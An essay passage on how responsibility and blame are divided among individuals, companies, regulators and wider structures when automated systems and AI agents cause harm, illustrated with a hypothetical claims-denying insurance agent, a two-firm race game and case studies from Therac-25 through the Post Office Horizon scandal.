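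A company with no procedure for asking whether its conduct is right does not meet that condition, so the most careless companies might escape blame. To prevent this, List proposes that powerful organizations in high-stakes settings should need a license to operate, which they would get only by showing that they have such procedures. A ferry company without them would not have been allowed to run ferries. The insurer in the claims case might have to name an officer with the authority to stop an agent that treats claimants unfairly. Where there is no licensing system, one can still blame the directors who left the company without such an officer.

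List later proposed a similar condition for AI, according to *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to him. Regulators would permit autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if its designers had made it moral or someone had agreed to take over liability for it. The reply argues that requiring moral AI is too demanding, given the technical difficulties, and that an agreement to take over liability can fill a responsibility gap only with independent grounds for holding the group responsible. This seems correct about culpability, since a contract cannot make a company guilty. But a contract can create a duty to pay, which may be all the claimants need.

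*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) suggests applying the corporate model to collectives of AI agents. When many agents cause a harm together, it may be that none of them is fully responsible, and the paper notes that corporate law already deals with this problem by treating the firm as one legal entity. The comparison works best for agents run by one company. A firm has assets, a board and an address, whereas agents that belong to different owners and meet briefly online are more like the pedestrians in the stampede.

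### Who pays a company's fine

A common objection to punishing companies is that the punishment falls on people who did no wrong. List himself thinks a group has no experiences, so a company cannot suffer any more than Sparrow's weapon can. Suppose a regulator fines the insurer $50 million. A teachers' pension fund that owns a tenth of the shares loses about $5 million, while the manager who set the Friday deadline may own no shares. If the insurer lays off staff to save money, the clerk could lose her job.

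One reply is that all punishment has side effects. For example, sending a parent to prison also hurts the children. But the parent is guilty and bears most of the punishment, whereas a company's fine may not cost a guilty person anything.

A better reply is that the money need not be a punishment. Kelly's *Reparative Justice* (2018) distinguishes the fault that can justify making someone repair a harm from the full moral culpability that feelings of retribution would require. On this view, the insurer can owe the claimants their money without anyone at the company deserving to suffer. Shareholders also have less to complain about if they profited from settling claims quickly. List mentions another sanction, which is to restrict what the company may do, for example by banning automated denials. This would also cost shareholders money, but it would directly prevent a repetition.

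The objection therefore applies strongly to fining companies as retribution, but only weakly to making them compensate people or change their methods. It is also a reason to keep judging managers individually, because a reckless manager who knew that nobody had tested the agent loses nothing if the shareholders pay for everything.

### Shared responsibility without blame

Some harm comes from conditions that no organization controls. In her book *Responsibility for Justice*, Young described a single mother, Sandy, who has to move out when a developer converts her apartment building. She cannot raise the deposit for another apartment within reach of her job, so she faces homelessness. The landlords and agents she deals with treat her decently and follow the rules. Young called this a structural injustice because it results from many people pursuing ordinary aims in ordinary ways.

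Young thought blame was of little use here. In her social connection model, people share a duty, as in her example of the clothing trade, and can fulfill it only by acting together. *Iris Marion Young's "Social Connection Model" of responsibility* (2016) describes this responsibility as political rather than moral or legal. In Young's view, shoppers do nothing morally wrong by buying clothes from a sweatshop. She reserved the ordinary model of blame for people who break the law or do an identifiable wrong.

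*Why the Social Connection Model Fails* divides the model into two principles. The first is that a person shares the responsibility if and only if he or she participates in the unjust process. The second is that what the person should do about it depends roughly on power, privilege, interest and collective ability. In the claims case, the largest insurers have power, since smaller firms would probably copy their testing standards. Customers whose premiums are low because the insurers process claims cheaply have privilege, since they benefit from the process. The claimants have the strongest interest in changing it, and Young thought that victims share the responsibility too. Consumer groups and trade associations have collective ability because they already have members, staff and a way to make decisions.

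The paper argues that participation is neither necessary nor sufficient for this kind of responsibility. In the same case, a professor of insurance law who has no policy with any of these companies may be the best person to draft the missing rule, and it would be odd if her lack of a policy excused her from helping. A customer does participate, but may have no way of knowing how the insurer handles claims. Applying Young's four considerations can make the customer's share of the work very small, but it can't give the professor a share, because the first principle excludes her.

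In *Shared Responsibility for the Use of AI*, Buddeberg applies Young's ideas to AI. She argues that people share a responsibility to examine AI systems by the standard of justice and to examine the norms that guide their use. This addresses something Hilbert's layers left out, because people can have a duty to notice that no rule covers automated denials and to ask for one. But the duty is so widely shared that it is difficult to say when a particular person has failed to fulfill it.

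### When people neglect a shared duty

According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Young left *Responsibility for Justice* unfinished, and it appeared with a foreword by the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. Nussbaum objects there that Young lets people off too easily. She argues that someone who has a duty to help change an unjust process this year and does nothing can be blamed for that next year. In Young's model, the duty always concerns the future, so people who keep neglecting it never become guilty.

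Suppose that in January the five insurers learn that agents sometimes close files by denying valid claims. No insurer has done anything wrong yet. Their trade association could agree on a common test by June, but its members never put the matter on the agenda, and in December another agent denies a thousand claims. Under Young's model, the insurers would have the same responsibility in December as in January, which is to work together for a solution. Nussbaum would add that they deserve blame for failing to act in the eleven months in between.

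*Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* makes a similar objection. The paper praises Young's model for directing Americans toward abolishing what it calls the "war machine," including the network of overseas bases, instead of only regretting one war. But it argues that the model plays down the culpability of the American people, as a political collective, for voting to continue the Iraq war by re-electing George W. Bush.

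One defense of Young, which she gave herself, is that blame makes people defensive. A movement that needs the cooperation of thousands of customers would be unwise to begin by accusing them. This is a good reason not to express blame, but it does not show that nobody deserves it. Young's view is also more plausible for customers than for trade associations. It is hard to say what one customer should have done by June, while the association had a specific step available and enough time to take it. Nussbaum's objection seems right wherever one can name the step, the person who could have taken it and the date by which it was due.

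In *Risk Society* (1986) and later books, the German sociologist Ulrich Beck used the term "organized irresponsibility" for the way modern institutions produce serious hazards while their own rules prevent anyone from being held responsible for them. Suppose ten factories release the same dust and the law requires a sick resident to prove which one made her ill. She can't, so each factory is safer from a lawsuit than it would be if it were the only polluter.

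Beck's idea differs from the problem of many hands because he traced the difficulty to the rules of proof, which a legislature can change. It could make all ten factories pay into a fund, or require each one to show that its dust was harmless. A claimant who has to prove which of the model, the insurer's settings or the clerk's instruction caused her denial is in much the same position as the resident. Usually nobody planned this, though Beck's phrase can suggest that somebody did. But legislators who know how the rules work and keep them because the industry prefers them are open to the blame that Nussbaum had in mind.

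### Accident, misuse and structure in AI

Zwetsloot and Dafoe brought structural thinking into the debate on AI in 2019. They argued that the categories of accident and misuse draw attention to the last step before a harm, either a system's failure or a person's abuse of it. Policy then concentrates on that step, with ethical guidelines for engineers and punishment for offenders. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought that in many situations the risk would stay about the same if one person behaved differently, whereas both categories imply that it would fall considerably. They compared this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set off the snow.

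Technology can change the pressures on people. Some historians think that European railroads helped bring about the First World War because interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all. The trains worked as their builders intended, and nobody misused them. Existing pressures can also change how people build technology. When a self-driving Uber car killed someone in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake. The engineers feared that braking too often would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing their division.

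*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post that Jess Whittlestone co-wrote, used the Uber crash as an example of a risk with structural causes that one could also call an accident. The AI researcher David Krueger objected in a comment that he found it hard to imagine the engineers did not realize the car would be less safe. He thought they chose looking good over safety, and perhaps told themselves that their jobs left them no choice.

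In *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), Krueger objected to dividing existential risks from AI into accidents and misuse. He argued that "accident" suggests nobody could have predicted the effect, when the risk may have been painfully obvious, and that "misuse" suggests a villain, although almost nobody wants to destroy the world. He thought most of the danger came from people between these extremes, who are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to everyone for a large benefit to themselves.

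Rohin Shah replied that "structural" excuses people more than "accident" does. Krueger accepted this as a good point, but still worried that people who hear "accident" will think developers only need to be more careful, and will overlook the incentives that push developers to be less careful. Steven Byrnes, another AI researcher, also defended the word "accident". He argued that we would naturally say a driver who shut his eyes for twenty seconds on a dare had an accident, and that President Carter's commission on the accident at Three Mile Island assigned plenty of blame. Another commenter answered that road safety specialists are giving up the word because it sounds like an excuse.

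The participants agreed more than they seemed to. Krueger said he mainly objected to treating accident and misuse as the only two possibilities, and Byrnes agreed that they are not. A commenter on the forum post about structural risk suggested a legal scale instead, running from intent through known side effects, recklessness and negligence to genuine accident. This scale is close to the four grades of the Model Penal Code, and it is an improvement because people using it must say what someone knew. But it applies to individuals and does not account for incentives, so it cannot replace the structural question.

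Krueger and the forum post differ more seriously over what structure is. Krueger thinks the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, as climate change is. The post treats structure as a way of looking at any risk. If that is right, it makes no sense to ask what proportion of the risk is structural. The Uber case supports the post, because it would be arbitrary to count the crash as structural or individual. One can still ask how much the danger would have fallen if the engineers had been more careful, and how much if their division had been under less pressure.

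### A race between two firms

A simple game shows how competition can lead two firms to a result that neither prefers. Two insurers each decide whether to test a claims agent carefully or deploy it quickly. The table gives one insurer's profit in arbitrary units. The other insurer faces the same numbers.

| This insurer's choice | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 3 | 1 |
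| Fast | 4 | 2 |

Going fast earns an insurer 4 instead of 3 if its rival is careful, and 2 instead of 1 if its rival is fast. Game theorists call going fast a dominant strategy because it is better in both cases. Both insurers therefore go fast and earn 2 each, although they would have earned 3 each if both had been careful. The table doesn't include the claimants, who also lose.

Replacing one manager with a more conscientious one would not help much, because her firm would drop to 1 and the rival would still be fast. Now suppose a regulator charges any insurer that skips the tests an amount *c*. Going fast earns 4 − *c* against a careful rival and 2 − *c* against a fast one. Being careful is better in both cases if

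4 − *c* < 3 and 2 − *c* < 1,

and both of these are true whenever *c* is greater than 1. With a charge of 1.5, for example, going fast earns 2.5 instead of 3, or 0.5 instead of 1. Both insurers test their agents and earn 3, and neither ever pays the charge.

Rules that hold individual firms to account can therefore change the structure they compete in, so there is often no need to choose between accountability and market reform. A penalty for one firm's conduct changes what every firm can expect from its rivals. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe the same incentive in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, which discusses open marketplaces where developers sell add-on skills for AI agents. Testing how the skills work in combination benefits everyone, but the firm that does it bears the cost. They argue that without a requirement to test, it is rational for each firm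 to spend nothing on it.

The regulator has to apply the rule to both firms and enforce it. If only one insurer faces the charge, it will be careful while its rival goes fast, and it will earn 1, less than the 2 it earned before the rule. Enforcement matters because a firm will multiply the charge by the chance of having to pay it. A charge of 4 imposed on one offender in five costs only 0.8 on average, which is not enough. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought that the biggest obstacle to domestic rules was usually regulators' lack of money and expertise. Regulation between countries is even harder because no authority stands above them, though Zwetsloot and Dafoe cited the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying gases as a case in which governments cooperated.

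As in the earlier comparison of five insurers, a firm that goes fast has a better excuse if its rival is fast too. But no firm has much excuse for lobbying against a charge that would leave both better off. Real markets may be different. There would be no race to stop if customers valued careful insurers enough to make care more profitable than speed.

### The share left over

Hu and colleagues also propose a way to calculate responsibility for what AI agents do, including a share for institutions. They want developers to build agents that keep detailed records of which component did what, since they think responsibility is impossible to assign without them. The causal contribution of a party is then

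*probability of the harm, given what happened* − *probability of the harm if that party's decisions are taken out*.

Suppose the chance of mass denials in the claims case was 0.9. If it would have been 0.3 had the developer run the bulk tests, the developer's contribution is 0.6. If it would have been 0.1 had the insurer limited denials, the insurer's contribution is 0.8. If better wording would have reduced it only to 0.7, the clerk's contribution is 0.2. Each party gets a share of responsibility in proportion to its contribution, provided that a reasonably informed person in its position could have foreseen the harm. The remainder goes to the "institutional layer", which is responsible for standards, certification, monitoring and compensation. The shares must add up to 1.

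If the developer's share of responsibility is 0.3, the insurer's is 0.4 and the clerk's is 0.1, the shares add up to 0.8, so institutions are responsible for the remaining 0.2.

The regulator's 0.2 probably does not measure anything, because it depends on how someone scales the other three contributions. These add up to 1.6, so they have to be scaled down to serve as shares. Multiplying them by 0.5 gives the shares above and leaves 0.2 for the regulator. Multiplying them by 0.625 gives 0.375, 0.5 and 0.125, which leaves nothing, and multiplying them by 0.25 leaves 0.6. All three results keep the same proportions among the three contributions and satisfy the conditions Hu and colleagues set. Their method also includes a table of scores for factors such as standards and professional conduct, which could settle the scale, but people would have to fill it in by judgment.

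A remainder also changes for reasons unrelated to the institution. If the insurer's lawyers persuaded an arbitrator to cut its share from 0.4 to 0.3, the regulator's share would rise to 0.3 even though nobody had learned anything new about the regulator.

Hu and colleagues sensibly add that the institution bears the remainder only if it had the authority and capacity to close the gap and failed to do so. But if the regulator had no legal power over automated denials, nobody bears the 0.2, and the responsibility gap returns. Conversely, if the shares of the developer, the insurer and the clerk already add up to 1, the formula assigns the regulator no responsibility, even if it ignored a hundred complaints.

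It would be better to treat the regulator like any other party. If a rule requiring a human signature would have cut the chance of mass denials from 0.9 to 0.2, the regulator's contribution is 0.7. Whether it had the power to make the rule and reason to foresee the harm are separate questions. This method measures the regulator's contribution directly, without subtracting the other parties' shares from a total. It does not work for competition, which makes no decisions, so there one has to ask who could have changed the conditions of competition.

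The paper's experiments do not test the shares of responsibility. Hu and colleagues trained monitoring programs on the logs of AI agents and found that the programs predicted failed runs much better than chance, often early enough for someone to step in. In tests on web navigation, one warning sign was a badly aimed search query, which carried an estimated failure risk of 0.51. They interpreted it as a sign that the skill developer had failed to limit searches. Predicting that a run will fail does not establish who is responsible, though the warning may well be useful. They acknowledge that one can only approximate true causal contribution.

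Tibebu and Shemtaga took shares of responsibility that sum to less than 1 as proof that accountability had failed, whereas Hu and colleagues assign the remainder to an institution. Both assume that there is a fixed amount of responsibility to divide. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this, since it notes that a chain of responsibility in a system of many agents may have no unique and logical end. The assumption is doubtful for human beings too. If two people push a stranger's car off a cliff together, each may be fully to blame, and neither becomes only one-third to blame if another person helps. List similarly sees no reason why the responsibility of a company's members should add up to the company's own.

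Compensation payments do have to add up to the total owed. If the claimants lost $10 million, a tribunal could order the developer to pay $3 million and the insurer $4 million, charge the clerk's $1 million share to her employer instead of her, and take the last $2 million from a fund that all insurers support. The fund would pay because the claimants need the money, and nobody would have to prove that the fund was one-fifth to blame.

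## What accident inquiries found

Investigators of real accidents have to establish the facts from memos, computer logs and testimony, whereas the facts of the claims case were simply given. In the five cases that follow, a computer or a complicated machine did serious harm that nobody intended. Investigators looked for causes in individuals, in organizations and in wider conditions. Courts and governments then decided whom to punish and who should pay, and their conclusions often differed from the investigators'.

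### The Therac-25 overdoses

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state company, sold eleven hospitals and clinics the Therac-25, the radiation therapy machine that Nissenbaum discussed. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructed six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, some of them fatal. The first patient, a 61-year-old woman in Marietta, Georgia, told the technician "You burned me", and was told that this was not possible. The clinic's physicist later estimated that she had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads, each 75 to 100 times the usual 200. She lost a breast and the use of her arm.

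The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment needed an electron beam about 100 times stronger, which struck a metal target and passed through a filter before reaching the patient. A turntable moved the right equipment into place. If the strong beam came on while the target and filter were out of the way, the patient received a huge dose. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had mechanical interlocks and separate circuits to prevent this. AECL decided not to duplicate all of them in the Therac-25 and relied on software instead.

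In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays by mistake and quickly changed it to "e" for electrons. The software could miss part of such a correction if the operator finished it within about eight seconds. The machine delivered an overdose, stopped, and displayed "Malfunction 54", a code the operator's manual did not explain. She pressed the key to proceed, and the patient received a second overdose. The Therac-20 contained the same software error, but its interlocks protected patients from it.

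The operators seem to deserve little blame. Leveson and Turner cite a therapist at another clinic who saw about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, and an operator who was taught in training that the machine had so many safety mechanisms that an overdose was virtually impossible. One person wrote the software over several years and left AECL in 1986. In one lawsuit, no AECL employee who testified could describe the programmer's education or experience, and the parties settled before the lawyers could question the programmer.

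The evidence against the company is much stronger. AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded software errors and put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, without justifying the number. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL blamed a faulty switch, although its engineers could not reproduce the fault. It changed the switch system and claimed that the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer. Three months after AECL modified the machine in Yakima, Washington, that machine injured a patient. In February 1986 AECL told the Yakima hospital that an overdose was impossible and that there had been no other incidents, although the Georgia patient had sued the company three months earlier.

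The accidents also had structural causes. American rules required manufacturers and importers, but not hospitals, to report injuries from medical devices. A government study found that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) learned of less than 1 percent of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment failures in hospitals. Congress extended the reporting duty to hospitals in 1990. Designers in other industries were also replacing interlocks with software, so AECL's choice was not unusual.

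The Georgia patient settled out of court, and no one faced prosecution. Leveson and Turner said they wanted to help others learn, not to criticize the manufacturer. They considered "human error" a nearly useless explanation because it can describe almost any cause, even a worn part, which a technician should have replaced. Looking beyond human error is good advice for preventing accidents, but someone at AECL approved the letter to Yakima, and that person's culpability depends heavily on whether they knew about the lawsuit.

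### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that systems with both interactive complexity and tight coupling will have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see. Tight coupling means that events follow one another too fast, and with too little slack, for anyone to step in. A nuclear power plant has both properties. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a mistake in one department rarely brings down the rest. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they are a built-in feature of the system, even if they are rare.

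The overdose in Tyler fits this description. A quick correction at the keyboard interacted with the position of a turntable in another room, and the beam injured the patient before anyone could react. But AECL had plenty of time to investigate during the nineteen months between the first overdose and the last. The first overdose may have been a normal accident, but the later ones happened largely because the company did not follow up reports of the earlier ones.

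Critics of Perrow, including the Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins, have objected that his two properties are hard to measure and that his theory explains few actual disasters. Some also say that it excuses managers, since nobody can blame a manager for failing to prevent an inevitable accident. Perrow did not intend this. He thought most accidents came from ordinary failures, often through poor management, and he counted the Challenger disaster among them. He also held leaders responsible for choosing dangerous systems, and wanted society to abandon nuclear power. The objection applies more fairly to people who borrow his phrase "normal accident". A company that calls its accident "normal" should have to show that the accident was complex and explain why it chose to run such a system.

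### The decision to launch Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, and all seven people aboard died. A presidential commission chaired by former Secretary of State William Rogers found that the rubber O-rings sealing a joint in the right booster rocket had failed. O-rings stiffen in the cold, and forecasters had predicted about 26 degrees Fahrenheit for launch time.

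The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, advised NASA by telephone not to launch below 53 degrees. Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center challenged them. Thiokol's managers left the call to talk privately, then returned and recommended launching, though their engineers still objected. Stanley Reinartz, the shuttle project manager at Marshall, confirmed in testimony to the Commission that he had decided not to tell the officials above him. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, had placed a formal restriction on launches because of the seals and then waived it for six flights in a row. He testified that everyone had known about the problem. The Commission found that the senior officials who approved the launch did not know about the restriction or the waivers, and that they would very probably have stopped the launch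 if they had known all the facts.

Other people in Reinartz's and Mulloy's positions could have chosen differently, and the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that the Commission criticized Mulloy and Marshall especially harshly. But the emphasis on poor communication favors the most senior officials, because it suggests that nobody had informed them. Thompson's excuse for officials who had no way of knowing does not fully cover these senior officials, because they could have asked whether the contractor had concerns about launching in freezing weather.

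The organizational causes went back nine years. In 1977 a NASA engineer, Leon Ray, wrote that leaving the joint unchanged was unacceptable. He wrote memos in 1978 and 1979, both signed by his superior, and the Commission found no reply to either. Hot gas first damaged an O-ring in flight in 1981. When further damage occurred, NASA and Thiokol raised the amount they considered acceptable instead of grounding the shuttle to fix the joint.

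Budgets and schedules were decided higher up. NASA's evaluators had ranked Thiokol last of four bidders for design and development, but selection officials chose it in 1973 because its costs were the lowest. By 1986, according to the Los Angeles Times, there was "unrelenting pressure" for more flights while NASA was cutting back its safety programs. Congress and the White House had wanted a cheap shuttle that flew often, and no manager at Marshall could have changed that demand.

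Nobody was prosecuted. The government and Thiokol together paid $7.7 million to four of the seven families, and Thiokol gave up $10 million in fees without accepting legal liability. Mulloy left NASA later that year.

### Vaughan's normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years on the records of the Challenger decision. She had expected to find managers who knowingly broke safety rules to keep to a schedule. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) she concluded that they had mostly followed the rules, and that this was the problem. She called the process the normalization of deviance, and it worked roughly as follows:

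1. A flight returned with damage to an O-ring that the design did not allow for.
2. Engineers and managers analyzed it and found a reason to think that the seal still had a safety margin.
3. They recorded the risk as acceptable, using NASA's official procedure.
4. The shuttle flew again without an accident, which seemed to confirm their analysis.
5. They judged the next damaged O-ring against the new standard.

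The Commission described the same growing tolerance, but added that NASA had minimized the joint problems in briefings to senior managers. In Vaughan's account, a waiver was a formal step under NASA's rules, and the people who signed it believed what they wrote, which would make them at most negligent rather than reckless. Some of the Commission's evidence supports Vaughan. It found that during the readiness reviews, neither Thiokol's managers nor Marshall's project managers appeared to believe that the O-ring damage was a critical risk.

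Perrow, one of Vaughan's critics, thought power was a better explanation than culture, since the managers on the telephone call could overrule the engineers and did so. His criticism is reasonable for that evening but weaker for the years before it.

Normalization explains why sensible people kept flying with damaged seals between 1981 and 1985. It is a less convincing explanation for the evening before the launch, when the engineers told the managers that the cold was outside the range they had tested. A slow drift in standards can excuse people who were never warned, but the engineers who knew the joint best had warned these managers.

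### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat to take over if the system failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet away. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never predicted her path correctly. It determined that a crash was imminent only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had designed the car not to brake hard if braking could make a collision less severe but couldn't prevent it.

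The board named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she spent 34 percent of the trip looking down at it, including 23 glances in the last three minutes. The board found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also listed contributing causes, including Uber's poor assessment of risks, its weak supervision of operators, Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

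Uber had switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking and cut the crew from two people to one. It filmed the operators but rarely checked the recordings. Arizona did not require companies to submit a safety plan before testing with a person in the car, and the federal government only invited them to submit one. The city also played a small part, because a brick pattern on the median looked like a footpath, although signs directed pedestrians to the crosswalk. The city replaced the bricks with rocks after the crash.

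Zwetsloot and Dafoe traced the disabled emergency brake to competitive pressure on the engineers, but the board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, said the Volvo system was switched off over concern that its radar and Uber's would interfere with each other. Both accounts could be true, because Uber also limited hard braking in its own software, and Fortune (2019) reported that investigators had linked the disabled braking to a wish to reduce "erratic behavior". But the board did not list competition among the causes, so the crash is weaker evidence for a structural explanation than Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account suggests.

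The criminal case differed from the safety board's findings. The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the decision on charges to Sheila Polk, the prosecutor of another Arizona county. Polk (2019) wrote in a one-page letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, but did not explain why. She returned the case and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020 (*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*).

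In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that her lawyers disputed the story about the television show, saying she was reading work messages on another phone while the show played on the passenger seat. One lawyer told the judge that without a second employee in the car, a crash was bound to happen eventually. Uber settled with Herzberg's family and stopped testing in Arizona, but neither the company nor any of its managers faced charges.

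### Layers of defense

The British psychologist James Reason compared safety measures to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice is a layer of defense with holes in it, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Some holes are active failures, mistakes by people at the scene, such as an operator looking at her phone. Others are latent conditions, weaknesses that designers and managers created earlier, such as by deciding to use one operator instead of two.

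A simple calculation shows what removing layers can do. Suppose a car has automatic brakes, an observer and an operator, and each would miss one hazard in ten. If they fail independently, all three miss the same hazard with probability

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001.

If the company removes the brakes and the observer, the probability rises a hundredfold, to 0.1. The operator is no more careless than before, but her lapses have become far more dangerous. The managers greatly increased the risk without making any mistake on the night of the crash.

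The assumption that the layers fail independently is the weak point. Vasquez had driven the route 73 times without a crash, and after that many safe trips two people watching the car may both stop paying attention. A tight budget can also weaken several layers at once. Critics of the Swiss cheese model add that it does not define what counts as a hole, so it is much easier to use after an accident than before one. It also sets no limit on how far back an investigator should look for causes. Reason himself warned in 1997 that investigators might have gone too far in searching for causes remote from the event.

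### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" to describe what happens when an automated system fails and a human operator who had little control over it takes the blame. Just as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, blaming the operator protects the technology and the company behind it.

Vasquez is only a partial example. She broke a rule she knew and could probably have prevented the death, so it is reasonable to blame her. But the NTSB called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency of people to relax when a machine usually performs well. Uber had given her a job that people are known to do badly, and had then removed the colleague who might have noticed her distraction. The concept is most useful for explaining why prosecutors charged only her, but it does not show that she was innocent.

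The main criticism of Elish's moral crumple zone is that it describes where blame lands without establishing whether the blame is fair, which depends on what the operator controlled and knew. Medsker and Virmani (2026) raise a different objection in *The accountability vacuum*. They argue that the concept starts too late, because operators quietly correct many of a machine's errors before any accident, and the machine gets the credit for being reliable. They also warn that a company can create a moral crumple zone by requiring a person to approve an automated decision without giving that person the time, information or authority to refuse. In the claims case, a rule that a clerk must sign every denial would protect claimants only if she had time to read the files.

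### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had put larger engines on an old design, which changed how the plane handled in some steep maneuvers. To compensate, it added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down automatically. The plane had two sensors to measure the angle of its wings to the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. In both crashes that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS kept pushing the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it.

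Boeing had made MCAS considerably more powerful during development and left it out of the pilots' manual. A committee of the US House of Representatives concluded in 2020 that the crashes resulted from Boeing's faulty technical assumptions, its managers' lack of openness, and grossly insufficient oversight by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. Boeing was also under commercial pressure from Airbus, which was selling a rival plane with efficient new engines. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if its pilots needed simulator training for the MAX, and describing MCAS as a minor change helped it avoid a requirement for that training.

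People outside Boeing contributed too. Indonesian investigators found that a repair shop in Florida had probably miscalibrated the sensor on the first plane, and that the airline had kept the plane in service after a crew reported problems on the previous flight. That crew had faced the same malfunction and landed safely, but this is a weak reason to blame the pilots who crashed, because Boeing could not reasonably assume that every crew would quickly identify a system that the manual did not mention.

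Prosecutors tried one person, Mark Forkner, who had been Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX. They accused him of deceiving the FAA about MCAS. His lawyers said that he was a scapegoat and that Boeing's engineers had not told him about changes to the system. A jury acquitted him in March 2022. The jury was not convinced that Forkner had committed fraud, but it did not judge whether anyone else at Boeing was culpable.

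Boeing entered 2026 without a criminal conviction for the crashes. In 2021 it agreed to pay $2.5 billion to defer a criminal charge. About 70 percent of that was for its airline customers, $500 million was for the victims' families and $243.6 million was a penalty. In 2024 the Justice Department said that Boeing had broken the agreement, and Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the terms. In 2025 Boeing made a new agreement to pay or invest about $1.1 billion without pleading guilty, and the judge dismissed the case that November over the objections of many of the families. Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive at the time of both crashes, lost his job and later paid $1 million to settle civil charges that he had misled investors, without admitting wrongdoing.

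### The Post Office and Horizon

In 1999 the British Post Office began using Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Errors in the software could make it look as though money was missing. The Post Office demanded the money from the subpostmasters who ran the branches and prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. More than 900 people were convicted in cases that relied on Horizon data, some of them prosecuted by other authorities.

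In 2019 a High Court judge found that Horizon had contained bugs capable of causing such shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament passed a law in 2024 quashing hundreds more. A public inquiry led by a retired judge, Sir Wyn Williams, published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. It found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal. It also found that some Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the original version of Horizon could make errors, while the Post Office kept maintaining that Horizon's data was accurate.

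The subpostmasters are a much clearer example of a moral crumple zone than Vasquez. They could not inspect the software, and Fujitsu's staff could change branch accounts remotely. An organizational cause of the injustice was that the Post Office was the supposed victim, the investigator and often the prosecutor. A structural cause was that courts in England and Wales presumed a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, and the subpostmasters seldom had access to the records that might have provided it.

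Perrow's theory explains little here. *Normal Accidents* lists post offices among the simple, loosely coupled organizations, and the Post Office did have plenty of slack, since the prosecutions went on for more than a decade and any of them could have prompted it to check its software. Vaughan's theory better explains the conduct of employees who came to treat complaints as routine, but not that of anyone who knew about the bugs and concealed them.

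By June 2025 the government had paid more than £1 billion in compensation. Fujitsu acknowledged a moral duty to contribute but had not settled on an amount. Paula Vennells, a former chief executive of the Post Office, lost an honor she had received from the Queen. The police opened a criminal investigation of people involved in the prosecutions, which had convicted hundreds of innocent people years earlier, but had charged nobody by then and planned to wait for the rest of the inquiry's report.

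### The cases side by side

| Case | Individual causes | Organizational causes | Structural causes | Who faced punishment or paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 | Programming errors; operators overrode unclear warnings | Too few interlocks; AECL did not follow up reports | Hospitals had no duty to report injuries | No prosecutions; AECL faced lawsuits |
| Challenger | Managers overruled engineers and did not pass on objections | NASA and Thiokol accepted growing damage | Political demand for cheap, frequent flights | No prosecutions; the government and Thiokol paid families |
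| Uber | Vasquez watched her phone | One operator, disabled brakes, little supervision | Weak state and federal rules | Vasquez received probation; Uber settled |
| 737 MAX | Boeing staff withheld or failed to pass on information | MCAS relied on one sensor; the manual omitted it | Competition with Airbus; delegated certification | A jury acquitted Forkner; Boeing paid |
| Horizon | Some staff knew or should have known of errors | The Post Office investigated and prosecuted its own cases | Courts presumed that computers were reliable | Innocent subpostmasters; later the government paid |

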